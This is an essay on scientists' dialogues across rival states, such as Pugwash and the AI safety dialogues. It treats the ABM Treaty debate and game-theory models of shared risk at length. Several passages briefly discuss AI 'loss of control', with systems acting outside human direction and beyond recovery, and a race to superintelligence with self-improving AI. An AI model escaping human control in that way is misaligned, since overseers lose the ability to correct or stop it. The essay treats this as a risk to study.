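# Scientists' dialogues across rival states and the idea of shared risk, in nuclear arms control and AI

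## What scientists' dialogues are and how they might move governments

Scientists from rival states have sometimes met outside official diplomacy to discuss weapons and technologies that endanger all of their countries. The best-known series is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 and brought American, Soviet and other scientists together through the Cold War. Some historians credit participants with helping bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Since October 2023, senior artificial intelligence (AI) scientists from China and Western countries have met in a similar series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and signed joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI.

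In both series of dialogues, scientists argued that restraint by one side can benefit both. Governments in an arms competition usually assume that it cannot. Scientists cannot sign treaties or cancel weapons programmes, so any influence they have depends on persuading colleagues abroad, and then advisers, ministers and heads of state.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks between states by who takes part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which organises such meetings, uses three labels. Track I means official talks between governments. Track 1.5 brings officials and outside experts together in a less formal setting, as the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue did from 2004 to 2019. Track II involves only non-officials. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track II discussions that official negotiators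 later took over.

In practice the labels are imprecise. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* opens by saying that the term "defies easy definition". A professor at a Track II meeting may well advise a minister the following week. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) explain in *International AI safety dialogues* that the meeting is unofficial because participants speak in a personal capacity. They expect Chinese participants in AI meetings to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones, and they note a similar imbalance between Soviet and American scientists at Pugwash.

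Participants with such ties can take an argument to their leaders but may be less free to think aloud. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) describe this as an "autonomy dilemma" in *Track 2 Dialogues*, an evidence review for the United States Institute of Peace. They write that closeness to officials brings access and influence but weakens critical thinking. The review focuses on conflicts between identity groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, so its findings can be applied to arms control only with some caution.

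### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a standard account of why governments listen to outside experts at all. Peter Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called such experts an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

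1. principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
3. notions of validity, meaning the same tests for weighing evidence in their field;
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices aimed at the problem, presumably from a conviction that human welfare will benefit.

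This combination distinguishes epistemic communities from professions and interest groups. Members of a profession share causal beliefs and methods but no particular political aim, while members of an interest group share an aim but may disagree about causes. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermines their causal beliefs, but does not expect this of an interest group. Attending a conference does not make someone a member of an epistemic community. A single meeting can include members, sceptics, and people whom a government has sent to listen.

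In Haas's mechanism, leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem, often after a crisis, may be uncertain what their own interests are. Experts offer an explanation of cause and effect, and leaders form new interests based on it. If the experts also gain posts in ministries and advisory bodies, their view can outlast the crisis.

Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify what they already want, and can blame the experts if it goes badly. Earlier studies of science advice in the United States found that it had only slight and passing influence. Expert agreement also does not always favour cooperation. Coordination on international commodity arrangements collapsed after new knowledge indicated that cooperation would bring no joint gains. The theory is about the influence of expert communities, whether or not their views are correct.

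### Two framings and a worked example

A relative-advantage framing presents a technology as a contest to get ahead of a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect recent American examples, including President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A mutual-risk framing presents the same technology as a danger shared by all rivals, so that one side's restraint benefits every side.

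An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Two states each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same ones. In the right-hand half, both states lose 2 points whenever either one builds.

| This state's choice | Contest only: rival refrains | Contest only: rival builds | With shared loss: rival refrains | With shared loss: rival builds |
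|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Build | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the pure contest, a state does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still build.

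With the shared loss included, refraining is now the best choice if the rival refrains (3 against 2), and building is best if the rival builds (0 against −1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If *p* is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining yields an average of 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1, and building yields 2*p*. Refraining is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above one half.

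A larger danger lowers that threshold. For a shared loss of *L* points, the threshold is 1/*L*, so a loss of 4 would make refraining worthwhile at any probability above 25%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the same point in *The Manhattan Trap* about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs in the other, so the checks on compliance can be imperfect.

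Suppose that only one of the two states sees the shared loss. The other sees only the payoffs in the left-hand half of the table, so it builds whatever the first state does. The first state knows this and builds too, because 0 is better than −1. Therefore, even if scientists convince their own government of the danger, it will still build unless it believes that the rival government sees the danger too. Further study of the weapon cannot show that. The government needs evidence about what people on the other side think, which is the basic reason for talking across borders.

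Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also stress that states act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. In the region of their model that they name "Trust", both states prefer a mutual pause, but each fears that the other will race. Guest and colleagues suggest that a published summary of a dialogue could create common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried, so that neither side holds back safety measures because it believes the other will not reciprocate. However, experts could have this common knowledge without their governments having it.

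The example also assumes that one builder brings on the whole danger and that a second adds nothing, which a critic could reject. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works through this case and its opposite for AI systems that design their own successors. If dangers add up, a large enough danger makes refraining best whatever the rival does. In the table, a second builder would bring a second loss of 2, mutual building would leave each state with −2, and neither state would need to trust the other to refrain. If dangers do not add up, the players resemble two neighbours in a possibly flammable duplex who both like candles. Once one of them lights one, the other gains nothing by going without. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies in between.

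The size of the prize also matters. If the lone builder's payoff rises from 4 to 6, building is again the better choice in every case, even when the loss is shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes much further. In its model of a race where the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the catastrophic risk does not affect the decision to deploy, and a higher risk even widens the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss. Roussel and colleagues find instead that pausing is each state's best choice if losing control would be harmful enough. Their result differs because they allow catastrophe to count as worse than defeat. Whether governments rank the two that way is an empirical question, and scientists might hope to change minds about it.

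Even a government that fears catastrophe may race if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. The government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence to avoid the larger risk.

### Two kinds of shared danger

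"Shared risk" can mean two things. One is that each side can destroy the other. Two nuclear powers are mutually vulnerable when each could still do so after suffering a first strike, the attack that opens a nuclear war. The harm comes from the rival's weapons, and it happens only if someone decides to use them or panics in a crisis.

In the other, the technology itself may harm both sides, whoever owns it and even if nobody attacks. An early nuclear example was the fear that the first atomic test would destroy the earth's atmosphere. The current example is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control of them. Rendall and colleagues distinguish this danger from two older ones that any arms race brings, that the rival wins and that the race provokes a war.

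What scientists have to prove depends on whether the shared risk comes from mutual vulnerability or from the technology itself. Arguments from mutual vulnerability are largely about how people will behave, such as how a rival will respond to a new weapon or what a frightened leader will do. A state may also hope to escape its vulnerability by building something better, which gives it a reason to keep competing. If the danger is in the technology itself, the leading state can't escape it that way. But the argument for that danger rests on claims about how machines more capable than today's would behave, and experts dispute those claims.

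### From an argument to a lasting policy

For a mutual-risk argument to change what states do, scientists must form it and persuade foreign colleagues, those colleagues must reach decision-makers at home, policy must change because of the argument, and the change must last. Evidence that one step happened doesn't show that the next one did. Haas describes the research methods as "straightforward but painstaking." Researchers identify the members, establish what they believed, trace what they did, and test other explanations for leaders' decisions.

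The origin of an argument is the easiest part to document because papers, testimony and letters are dated. These should show scientists making the causal claim before their government adopted it. Otherwise, the scientists may have been repeating official policy.

Showing that a dialogue persuaded a foreign colleague requires a record of what the colleague thought before and after it. Agreement at the end, even a signature on a joint statement, is weak evidence because the colleague may have reached the same view alone, read it in a journal or received instructions. Changes of mind can also be short-lived. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that the positive effects of a dialogue sometimes reverse after participants go home, especially if the conflict continues.

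Minutes, memoranda, delegation lists and the names on background reports can show that a dialogue's participants had access to decision-makers, and so a chance to persuade them, but not that they succeeded. It also matters whether the argument reaches both governments. Fisher and colleagues compared four unofficial Israeli–Palestinian processes and report that ideas which reach only one side's leadership tend to fail, however well connected the participants are.

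The hardest thing to establish is whether policy changed because of the argument. This requires estimating the group's counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Good evidence would include private records in which leaders give the scientists' reasoning as their own, and a shift in position that follows the advice. Rival explanations, such as cost, technical disappointment or the wish for a diplomatic success, would also have to fail to account for the shift. Public use of the scientists' vocabulary proves little, since leaders can borrow it to defend a choice they made for other reasons. Haas recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, but with two superpowers and one treaty there is very little to compare.

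We can judge whether a government's belief in restraint has lasted by its budgets, deployments and conduct after the original leaders have left office, especially when restraint requires large sacrifices. A treaty can stay in force while the belief behind it fades, so the legal text is only part of the evidence.

### The trouble with success stories

Most of what scholars know about such dialogues comes from cases that researchers found worth studying. Fisher and colleagues note that the evidence on whether ideas pass from dialogues into policy rests mostly on single case studies. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that research on epistemic communities also relied mostly on single case studies and focused narrowly on groups of scientists.

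Studying only successful dialogues gives a misleading picture of the typical one. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists held fifty dialogues and two of them changed policy. Researchers who studied those two carefully might find that both had trust, frequent meetings and contacts in senior government posts, and recommend all three. If most of the other forty-eight had the same advantages, the recommendation would be worth little, and readers would not learn that only one dialogue in twenty-five changed policy.

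Timing also distorts the evidence, because governments are more likely to permit such meetings when they already want better relations. A dialogue and a later treaty may therefore both result from the same improvement in relations. Harms tend to go unrecorded too, since few people write case studies of them. Guest and colleagues warn that AI dialogues could spread technical know-how, increase interest in building more powerful systems, or make participants lose credibility at home.

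Pugwash and the ABM Treaty are the standard success story, and it is open to all of these objections. The case can still show how an argument passes from one scientist to another and then to a minister, and whether a large effect is possible. That may be enough for a funder who thinks one great success would make up for many failures. Estimating how often dialogues work would require a list of all of them, including the forgotten ones.

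## The argument that missile defence endangers both sides

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming nuclear missiles with radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. During the 1960s, some American scientists and strategists argued that if a superpower defended its cities this way, both superpowers would become less safe. They said city defences would weaken "crisis stability" by making it more tempting to strike first in a crisis, and "arms-race stability" by pushing the other side to build more missiles.

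### Why a state might want its enemy's missiles to survive

The argument grew out of earlier work on surprise attack. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling (1960) assumed that American security would continue to depend on the threat of retaliation, and asked how to make that threat less dangerous. He wanted retaliatory forces to be more secure, less prone to accidents and under less pressure to fire quickly before an enemy destroyed them. He thought the United States could even collaborate with its enemies to achieve this. Schelling saw that this approach upset the usual moral ranking of weapons. He counted a missile that could destroy a city but not hit enemy missiles as stabilising, because it gave neither side a reason to strike first. He compared the standoff between two retaliatory forces to "an exchange of hostages".

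Schelling and Halperin (1961) wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* that the most mischievous feature of modern strategic weapons was the advantage they might give to whoever started a war. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this matters even if both governments want peace, because a government that thinks war is coming may strike first out of fear that it will otherwise be attacked.

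That December Morton Halperin described how an accident could set this off, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961). Country A may know that an explosion was accidental, but it also knows that country B will probably expect retaliation and therefore attack. So A has to act as if it did not know the explosion was an accident. Halperin's remedy was for both sides to have forces that could survive an attack, and for each to know that the other had them. He thought this would probably protect against war more safely than total disarmament.

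If safety requires that the Soviet Union can always retaliate, it also requires that Soviet missiles can always reach American cities. Jervis notes that the early writers rarely said outright that the United States would be better off if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy, although their reasoning implied it. Opponents of missile defence had to say it, because defending American cities would weaken Soviet retaliation just as an attack on Soviet missile bases would. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that people who hold this view therefore class city defences as offensive weapons.

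### A crisis with and without interceptors

In a hypothetical case, each side has 1,000 warheads, and a first strike would destroy 90% of the victim's. The victim would then fire its remaining 100 at the attacker's cities. No sane government would accept a hundred nuclear explosions on its cities to win a war, so neither side attacks.

Now one side places 200 interceptors around its cities, each of which stops one warhead. If the rival fires all 1,000 warheads at those cities, 800 get through and destroy the country anyway. But if the owner of the interceptors strikes first, only 100 warheads come back, and the interceptors stop them all. The defence is therefore far more useful to a country that attacks first than to one that waits, and the rival's planners will notice this whatever the owner says about its intentions.

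Suppose a leader scores the damage from being struck first at 100, and the damage from a retaliation by 100 warheads at 90, since a hundred warheads would destroy most large cities. If *q* is the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack, the expected damage is 100*q* from waiting and 90 from striking first, so striking first looks better only if the leader is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If interceptors reduce the damage from retaliation to 20, the threshold drops to 20%. If they stop the retaliation completely, any suspicion is enough. When both sides have interceptors, each knows that the other's threshold has fallen too, which gives each more reason to suspect an attack.

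This result depends heavily on its assumptions:

- The attacker can destroy 90% of the other side's force. If half of the warheads are in submarines that it cannot find, more than 500 survive and more than 300 land despite the interceptors.
- The attacker has warheads to spare. With one warhead per missile, it would use up roughly its whole arsenal to destroy 900 of the enemy's. The strike makes sense only if one warhead can destroy several, for example by hitting a missile that carries many warheads or a base full of bombers.
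- Every interceptor works, and any of them can protect any city.
- The attacker trusts these figures enough to bet the country on them.

The last of these is the hardest to believe. Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, two leading opponents of missile defence, observed that an attacker would be almost as uncertain as the defender about how a nuclear war would go. A calm leader would probably not attack with the outcome so uncertain. The argument is about a frightened leader who believes war is coming anyway and needs only to think that going first would be less bad than waiting.

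### How a shield can leave its owner worse off

In the example, the country facing 200 interceptors can no longer retaliate. To land 100 warheads again, it needs 300 to survive a first strike. If only a tenth of its force survives, it needs 3,000 warheads in total, 2,000 more than before. A full attack would then land 2,800 warheads on the defended country, compared with 1,000 before it had interceptors.

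The tenfold multiplication assumes that 10% of the warheads survive however many there are, so the attacker must enlarge its own force as the target grows. If the attacker can still destroy only 900 warheads, the victim needs just 1,200 to have 300 left. It could also keep its original 1,000 and protect them better, since a survival rate of 30% would leave the same 300. The example therefore shows that the rival has a strong reason to respond to a shield, and that a nervous rival who plans for the worst may respond far out of proportion. It doesn't prove that a shield must cause a huge build-up.

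Wiesner and York (1964), in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, explained why planners tend to do this. Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had been the Pentagon's chief scientist. They pointed out that large weapons systems take years to build, so an engineer has to design against the forces an enemy might have years later. A rival will therefore respond to what a shield might become as well as what it can do today.

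American missile designers did not take missile defence seriously at first, but when it began to look possible in principle, they invented a family of devices to defeat it. Wiesner and York concluded that work on defence was the best way to promote the invention of weapons that nullify it.

They argued more broadly that both superpowers were gaining military power but losing security. In the early 1950s a Soviet attack could have killed millions of Americans, later in the decade tens of millions, and by 1964 about 100 million, even though American forces had grown throughout. The Soviet Union's position was similar but worse. They judged that "this dilemma has no technical solution" and wanted a comprehensive test ban, followed by disarmament. They wrote from the standpoint of American national interest, but believed that a Soviet military technologist could write an almost identical article.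 Their argument fully treats the risk as shared, because experts on either side could check the analysis behind it.

### Whether a defence could work

Wiesner and York thought that an airtight missile shield would be dangerous if one power had it, and also that nobody could build one. Even an imperfect shield could be dangerous in a crisis. It would fail against a full attack, but it might stop the weakened retaliation of a country that had just lost most of its missiles.

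They began their case against an airtight shield with the Battle of Britain, where shooting down 10% of the attacking bombers was enough to win, because at that rate each bomber delivered only about ten loads of explosive before it was lost. A nuclear attacker might have ten missiles for every important target and need only one to get through, so a defence that stopped 90% of them would still fail.

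Under a formula used for missile reliability, if each of *N* missiles has a chance *r* of reaching its target, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Ten missiles that each have a 10% chance of getting past the interceptors therefore have a 65% chance of destroying a city. To bring that below 10%, the defence must stop about 99 of every 100 missiles, in its first real use and with only a few minutes' warning.

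The attacker can make interception much harder. Wiesner and York described light decoys, which look like warheads to radar in space but fall behind them in the atmosphere, and heavier ones that still resemble warheads until the last minute. One rocket can also release several warheads. Nike-Zeus, the first American design, was meant to shoot down warheads one at a time. These devices would have overwhelmed it, and the Pentagon abandoned it. Its designers had planned for the missiles of the early 1960s, but even on schedule it would not have covered most of the population until about 1970, and it would then have had to serve for another decade.

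The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe extended this argument in "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems", an article in *Scientific American* in March 1968. The Johnson administration had announced a "light" system called Sentinel, intended mainly to stop a small Chinese attack. Garwin and Bethe argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. Balloons and clouds of metal wire travel alongside a warhead in space, where there is no air to separate them. A nuclear explosion at high altitude strips electrons from the surrounding air, which then absorbs radar waves, so later warheads can approach undetected behind it. The defender's own nuclear-tipped interceptors can blind its radars in the same way. The radars are also obvious first targets because they are few and fragile. Garwin and Bethe expected that a light system would create demand for a heavy one, and that the Soviet Union would respond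 by building more missiles.

Supporters of Sentinel assumed that China's first long-range missiles would be too crude to carry such devices. Time's *The ABM* quoted Bethe's reply that the American system would probably determine what the Chinese deployed.

Cost was a further objection. If an attacker can add a warhead for less than the defender pays to stop it, the defender loses the arms race even with perfect interceptors. Decoys help the attacker, because a missile with one warhead and nine convincing decoys uses up ten interceptors. The attacker can also choose which targets to concentrate on. If the 200 interceptors in the example are short-range ones spread over 50 cities, each city has four. A retaliation by 100 warheads can then send five at each of 20 cities and destroy all 20, although the defender has twice as many interceptors as there are incoming warheads.

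But the cost comparison does not always favour the attacker. A country that expects to lose 90% of its force must buy ten new warheads to have one more left for retaliation. An interceptor could then cost several times as much as a warhead and still cost less than those ten. The scientists' cost argument is strongest if the new warheads go into submarines or other places where nearly all of them would survive.

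Technical assessments also differed. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could quickly deploy a defence and then upgrade it to stay effective against China, and possibly against the Soviet Union. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a full system might save 50 million to 80 million American lives in an all-out war. Wiesner told Time that without vital data on the attacking missiles or the interceptors, people "just pick some numbers that seem rational" and use them to make their point, a criticism that applies to estimates on both sides.

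### Brennan's objection

The best-known critic of this reasoning was Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in New York State. Brennan had himself worked in arms control. He had assisted Schelling and Halperin with their book and written for *Arms Control*, the 1960 special issue of Daedalus that had a foreword by Wiesner and in which Schelling's essay first appeared.

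In 1969 Brennan published *The Case for Missile Defense* in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. His central objection was that a government with money to spend on its safety should buy protection for its own people rather than the ability to kill the other side's. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians", he wrote that year, as quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*. He expected Soviet leaders to prefer live Russians to dead Americans, so he thought that defence could be a common interest too.

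In *For the ABM* (1969), Brennan favoured negotiating with the Soviet Union and wanted both countries to build massive defences rather than expand their other forces. This position is harder to answer than the claim that only America should have a shield. Brennan supported Safeguard, the system with which President Nixon replaced Sentinel, but thought it was too small and had the wrong goal. It would protect the American missiles that were meant to threaten Russian lives, and he thought it should protect people instead.

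Deterrence can also fail. The threat of retaliation may restrain a leader who is considering an attack, but it can't stop a missile launched by mistake. Two hundred working interceptors would stop that missile, or an attack by a small nuclear power. In a full-scale war, each warhead they stopped might save hundreds of thousands of people.

Schelling had used the word "hostages" as a neutral description, but Fred Iklé used it as an accusation in *Foreign Affairs* in 1973, comparing the strategy to the mass killing of hostages, a form of warfare condemned since the Dark Ages. The Atlas Society, which promotes Ayn Rand's philosophy, also argues that a state has no right to place its citizens' survival in a hostile government's hands.

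Brennan's colleagues also argued that defences would make disarmament easier. In a 1963 Hudson Institute study, which *From the Archive* (2023) reprints in part, they proposed "arms control through defense", reasoning that a country with good defences could take the risk of trusting limits on offensive missiles. For example, if a treaty abolished all nuclear missiles and one country secretly kept 50, it could dictate terms to an undefended rival, but the hidden missiles would be worth very little against a rival with 200 working interceptors.

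### How the two camps answered each other

Opponents of missile defence replied that governments did not really have the choice Brennan described. Interceptors do not make a country safe if the rival then restores its own ability to retaliate. The country may end up with an expensive defence system and more warheads aimed at its cities than before. Brennan answered that the rival need not do this. If both governments prefer saving lives, they can agree to limit missiles and build defences instead.

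The earlier numbers show that each side of this exchange was partly right. In the table, both countries have 200 perfect interceptors that can cover any city, and a first strike still destroys 90% of the victim's warheads.

| Warheads on each side | Land in a full attack on cities | Survive a first strike | Land in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 0 |
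| 3,000 | 2,800 | 300 | 100 |

If each country has 200 warheads, neither can hurt the other, which is the situation Brennan wanted. If each has 3,000, both can retaliate, which is the situation his opponents relied on. Both situations could be stable. But if each has more than 200 and up to 2,000, an attacker can disarm its victim, escape retaliation and still threaten undamaged cities with its remaining warheads. Countries would have to pass through this dangerous range to get from mutual retaliation to mutual defence, whether they cut warheads or added interceptors.

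Brennan's position is easier to defend if each side first makes its missiles harder to destroy. The dangerous range shrinks as more of each force can survive a first strike, and it disappears if all of it can. Halperin's advice about forces that can survive an attack would then be a first step towards defending cities. But Brennan's position still depends on interceptors that work almost perfectly, and the technical case against those was strong. His moral argument was stronger than his argument about what engineers could deliver in 1969. His opponents' only good answer to the moral argument was that the protection he wanted was out of reach. Bethe, Garwin and two co-authors were still making that case in 1984, against President Reagan's plan for defences in space. They wrote in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* that the system was unlikely ever to protect the whole nation but sure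 to expand the arms race.

The camps disagreed less about defending missile bases. Interceptors around missile silos are stabilising by the logic of retaliation, because they help the victim's forces survive and leave the attacker's cities exposed. The Federation of American Scientists (1969), which opposed both Sentinel and Nixon's revised plan, sent its members a background paper on using ABM in this way. But a rival may find it hard to tell a silo defence from the start of a city defence. *A Case for Missile Defense*, an April 1969 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that Sentinel, a system for protecting cities from China, was better at protecting missiles.

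Some of the disagreement was about why wars happen. Reassuring the enemy makes sense if wars start because frightened governments misread each other, as many people believe happened in 1914. If they start because an aggressor expects to get away with it, as in 1939, reassurance is a mistake and the defender should want every advantage it can get. Jervis points out that both views can be right, since even an aggressive state may blunder into a war it doesn't want. Even people who agreed about the effects of missile defence could disagree about policy. At the 1963 Senate hearings on the partial test ban, which Time covered in *The Atomic Arsenal*, the physicist Edward Teller said that an effective missile defence could upset the balance between the superpowers. Wiesner and York also believed this, and it made them worry about such defences, but Teller saw it as a reason to oppose a treaty that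 would slow America's work on one.

A separate problem was the United States' promise to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. That promise looks less believable if both superpowers can always retaliate, because keeping it would be suicidal. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that America could not accept so much crisis stability. Jervis answers that a war in Europe could escalate without anyone intending it, and that this risk is enough to deter an attack.

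The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, noticed that the two sides had swapped positions on nuclear deterrence during the argument. Supporters of ABM, most of whom had believed in deterrence, now led the attack on it, while opponents of ABM, who were mostly on the left and had distrusted deterrence, became its firmest defenders. This suggests that some people chose a side on the weapon first and found the theory afterwards. That concern applies less to Schelling and Halperin, who had set out their reasoning about surprise attack years before the fight over Safeguard.

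Brennan's career also complicates the idea of an epistemic community. He had the same training in strategy as his opponents, wrote alongside them, and also wanted agreements with Moscow, but he reached the opposite conclusion about whether to defend cities. A Soviet scientist who asked American arms controllers about missile defence could therefore have heard either view.

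## How Pugwash and the Soviet–American study group operated

In the early 1960s, Soviet and American scientists had few places to discuss missile defence with each other. The Pugwash conferences were one, and a smaller study group that grew out of them became another. Both depended on governments letting their scientists attend and on rules about what participants could repeat afterwards.

### From a manifesto to a conference

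On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war, at Caxton Hall in London (The Caravan, *Editor's Pick*, 2025). Nine of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, who had died three months earlier. The manifesto urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to hold a conference about the danger.

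No Soviet scientist signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020), a study based on the records of the Soviet Pugwash Committee, offers a partial explanation. Russell had sent a draft to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. The Communist Party leadership approved Skobeltsyn's reply, which was cautiously positive but asked for a meeting to edit the text. Russell published the text without holding that meeting.

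The conference took another two years to arrange. The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain. They had already turned down two offers of money that depended on where they met. The Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis wanted Monte Carlo, and the Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton wanted his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. After Suez they accepted Eaton's offer.

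Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash in July 1957. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four from the Soviet Union. Lüscher's archival account indicates three: Skobeltsyn, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin. The fourth member of the delegation, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator but also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

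Two of the participants, Skobeltsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, had attended the same St Petersburg high school, according to a recollection on the website Thinkers Lodge Histories. Rabinowitch, a biophysicist, edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and was the main American organiser.

### Private but not secret

That December a five-man Continuing Committee took charge of the conferences. It had one Soviet member, Skobeltsyn, until 1958, when the Americans, the British and the Soviets took three seats each. The committee wanted to influence governments, help scientists communicate and educate the public. These aims called for different kinds of meeting, so it planned small private ones for people with influence at home and large public ones that would issue declarations. At the end of a conference in Austria in September 1958, its Vienna Declaration was read to an audience of 10,000.

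The committee surveyed scientists about what kind of meeting they preferred. Most Western respondents wanted small conferences or study groups on specific problems, while an overwhelming majority of the Soviet scientists who replied wanted large open meetings aimed at public opinion. The response rate was 20% in the West and 83% in the Soviet Union, where the Academy of Sciences ran the survey. The Soviet answers may therefore reflect official policy as much as private opinion.

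By 1960 the small private meeting had become the usual form. The committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Participants circulated papers in advance and could not tell outsiders who had said what. The committee sent the proceedings to past participants and heads of government but kept them from the press, a policy it described as "private but not secret". The organisers provided side rooms and arranged picnics and walks, where two people could talk away from the rest of their delegations.

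Scientists at these meetings liked to say that they represented only themselves and shared a common language. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, because the scientists' arguments regularly followed Cold War lines, but they still think the myths were useful because they gave rivals a reason to come and to return after a bad meeting.

Because the meetings were private, delegates could try out ideas without defending them in the newspapers. Privacy also left historians with little evidence of what the delegates said. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that classified records and informal working methods make Pugwash's influence hard to assess.

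### Cyrus Eaton's money

Eaton paid for the first two conferences and for the fifth, which returned to his lodge in 1959. His office in Cleveland also supplied the staff. At the second conference, in 1958 at Lac Beauport in Quebec, his assistant Betty Royon and her colleagues processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes, sometimes working through the night. Public money paid for most of the 1958 conference in Austria, but the Americans had to raise the money for their own travel. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. The fourth conference had neither his money nor his staff, and the British physicist Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general of Pugwash, thought it was poorly organised.

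In *Patronage Impossible*, Sachse (2020) traces how Eaton's generosity became a liability. Eaton held his own summer retreats at the lodge, also under the name Pugwash, and newspapers confused them with the scientists' conferences. He publicly praised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and attacked American foreign policy. In May 1960 a summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. As Khrushchev left Paris, he chatted with Eaton and his wife for twenty minutes in front of the press cameras. In July a Soviet delegation came to Pugwash to give Eaton the Lenin Peace Prize.

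That September a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next session of "his" scientists' conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and the other two American members of the committee replied in the *Bulletin* that Eaton had not started the conferences or had any say in their content. They wrote that in future he could attend only as a guest and could not contribute money.

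The American members worried about the presidential election, then two months away. Scientists with government connections were already withdrawing from the Moscow conference for fear of attacks at home. The Soviet members did not share this alarm at first. Topchiev pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and thought a good press officer could correct any wrong impressions.

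In *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms*, Zaidi argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss Eaton as naive. Zaidi thinks Eaton was sincerely committed to peace and was competing with the scientists for influence over the conferences. That may well be right, but the scientists needed officials in Washington to listen to them, and a friend of Khrushchev could not make that happen, however sincere he was. National Pugwash groups later paid annual contributions to replace Eaton's money, although the American group was always short of funds.

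### What the Soviet leadership wanted

The party leadership approved each Soviet delegate and gave the delegation written instructions. The instructions for Lac Beauport ran to twelve pages. The delegates were to work for a ban on nuclear tests and remind the other participants of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched the previous October. At the 1958 meeting in Austria, they were to get the participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East.

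Soviet leaders also used the conferences at home. Weeks after the first one, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed using the scientists' movement to reinforce Soviet demands for disarmament. The party ordered a press campaign and a conference in Moscow, which more than 2,000 scientists and scholars attended in September 1957. The chemist Nikolai Semenov told them that Soviet scientists and their government had the same view of atomic weapons.

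Soviet delegates therefore had to seem independent enough for colleagues abroad to listen to them and loyal enough for the party to keep sending them. Topchiev, who led the delegation, was a party member and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. In Austria he read out a telegram from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took this as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated official policy. Topchiev reported to the Academy that his delegation had answered them by presenting the telegram as evidence that scientists influenced the government.

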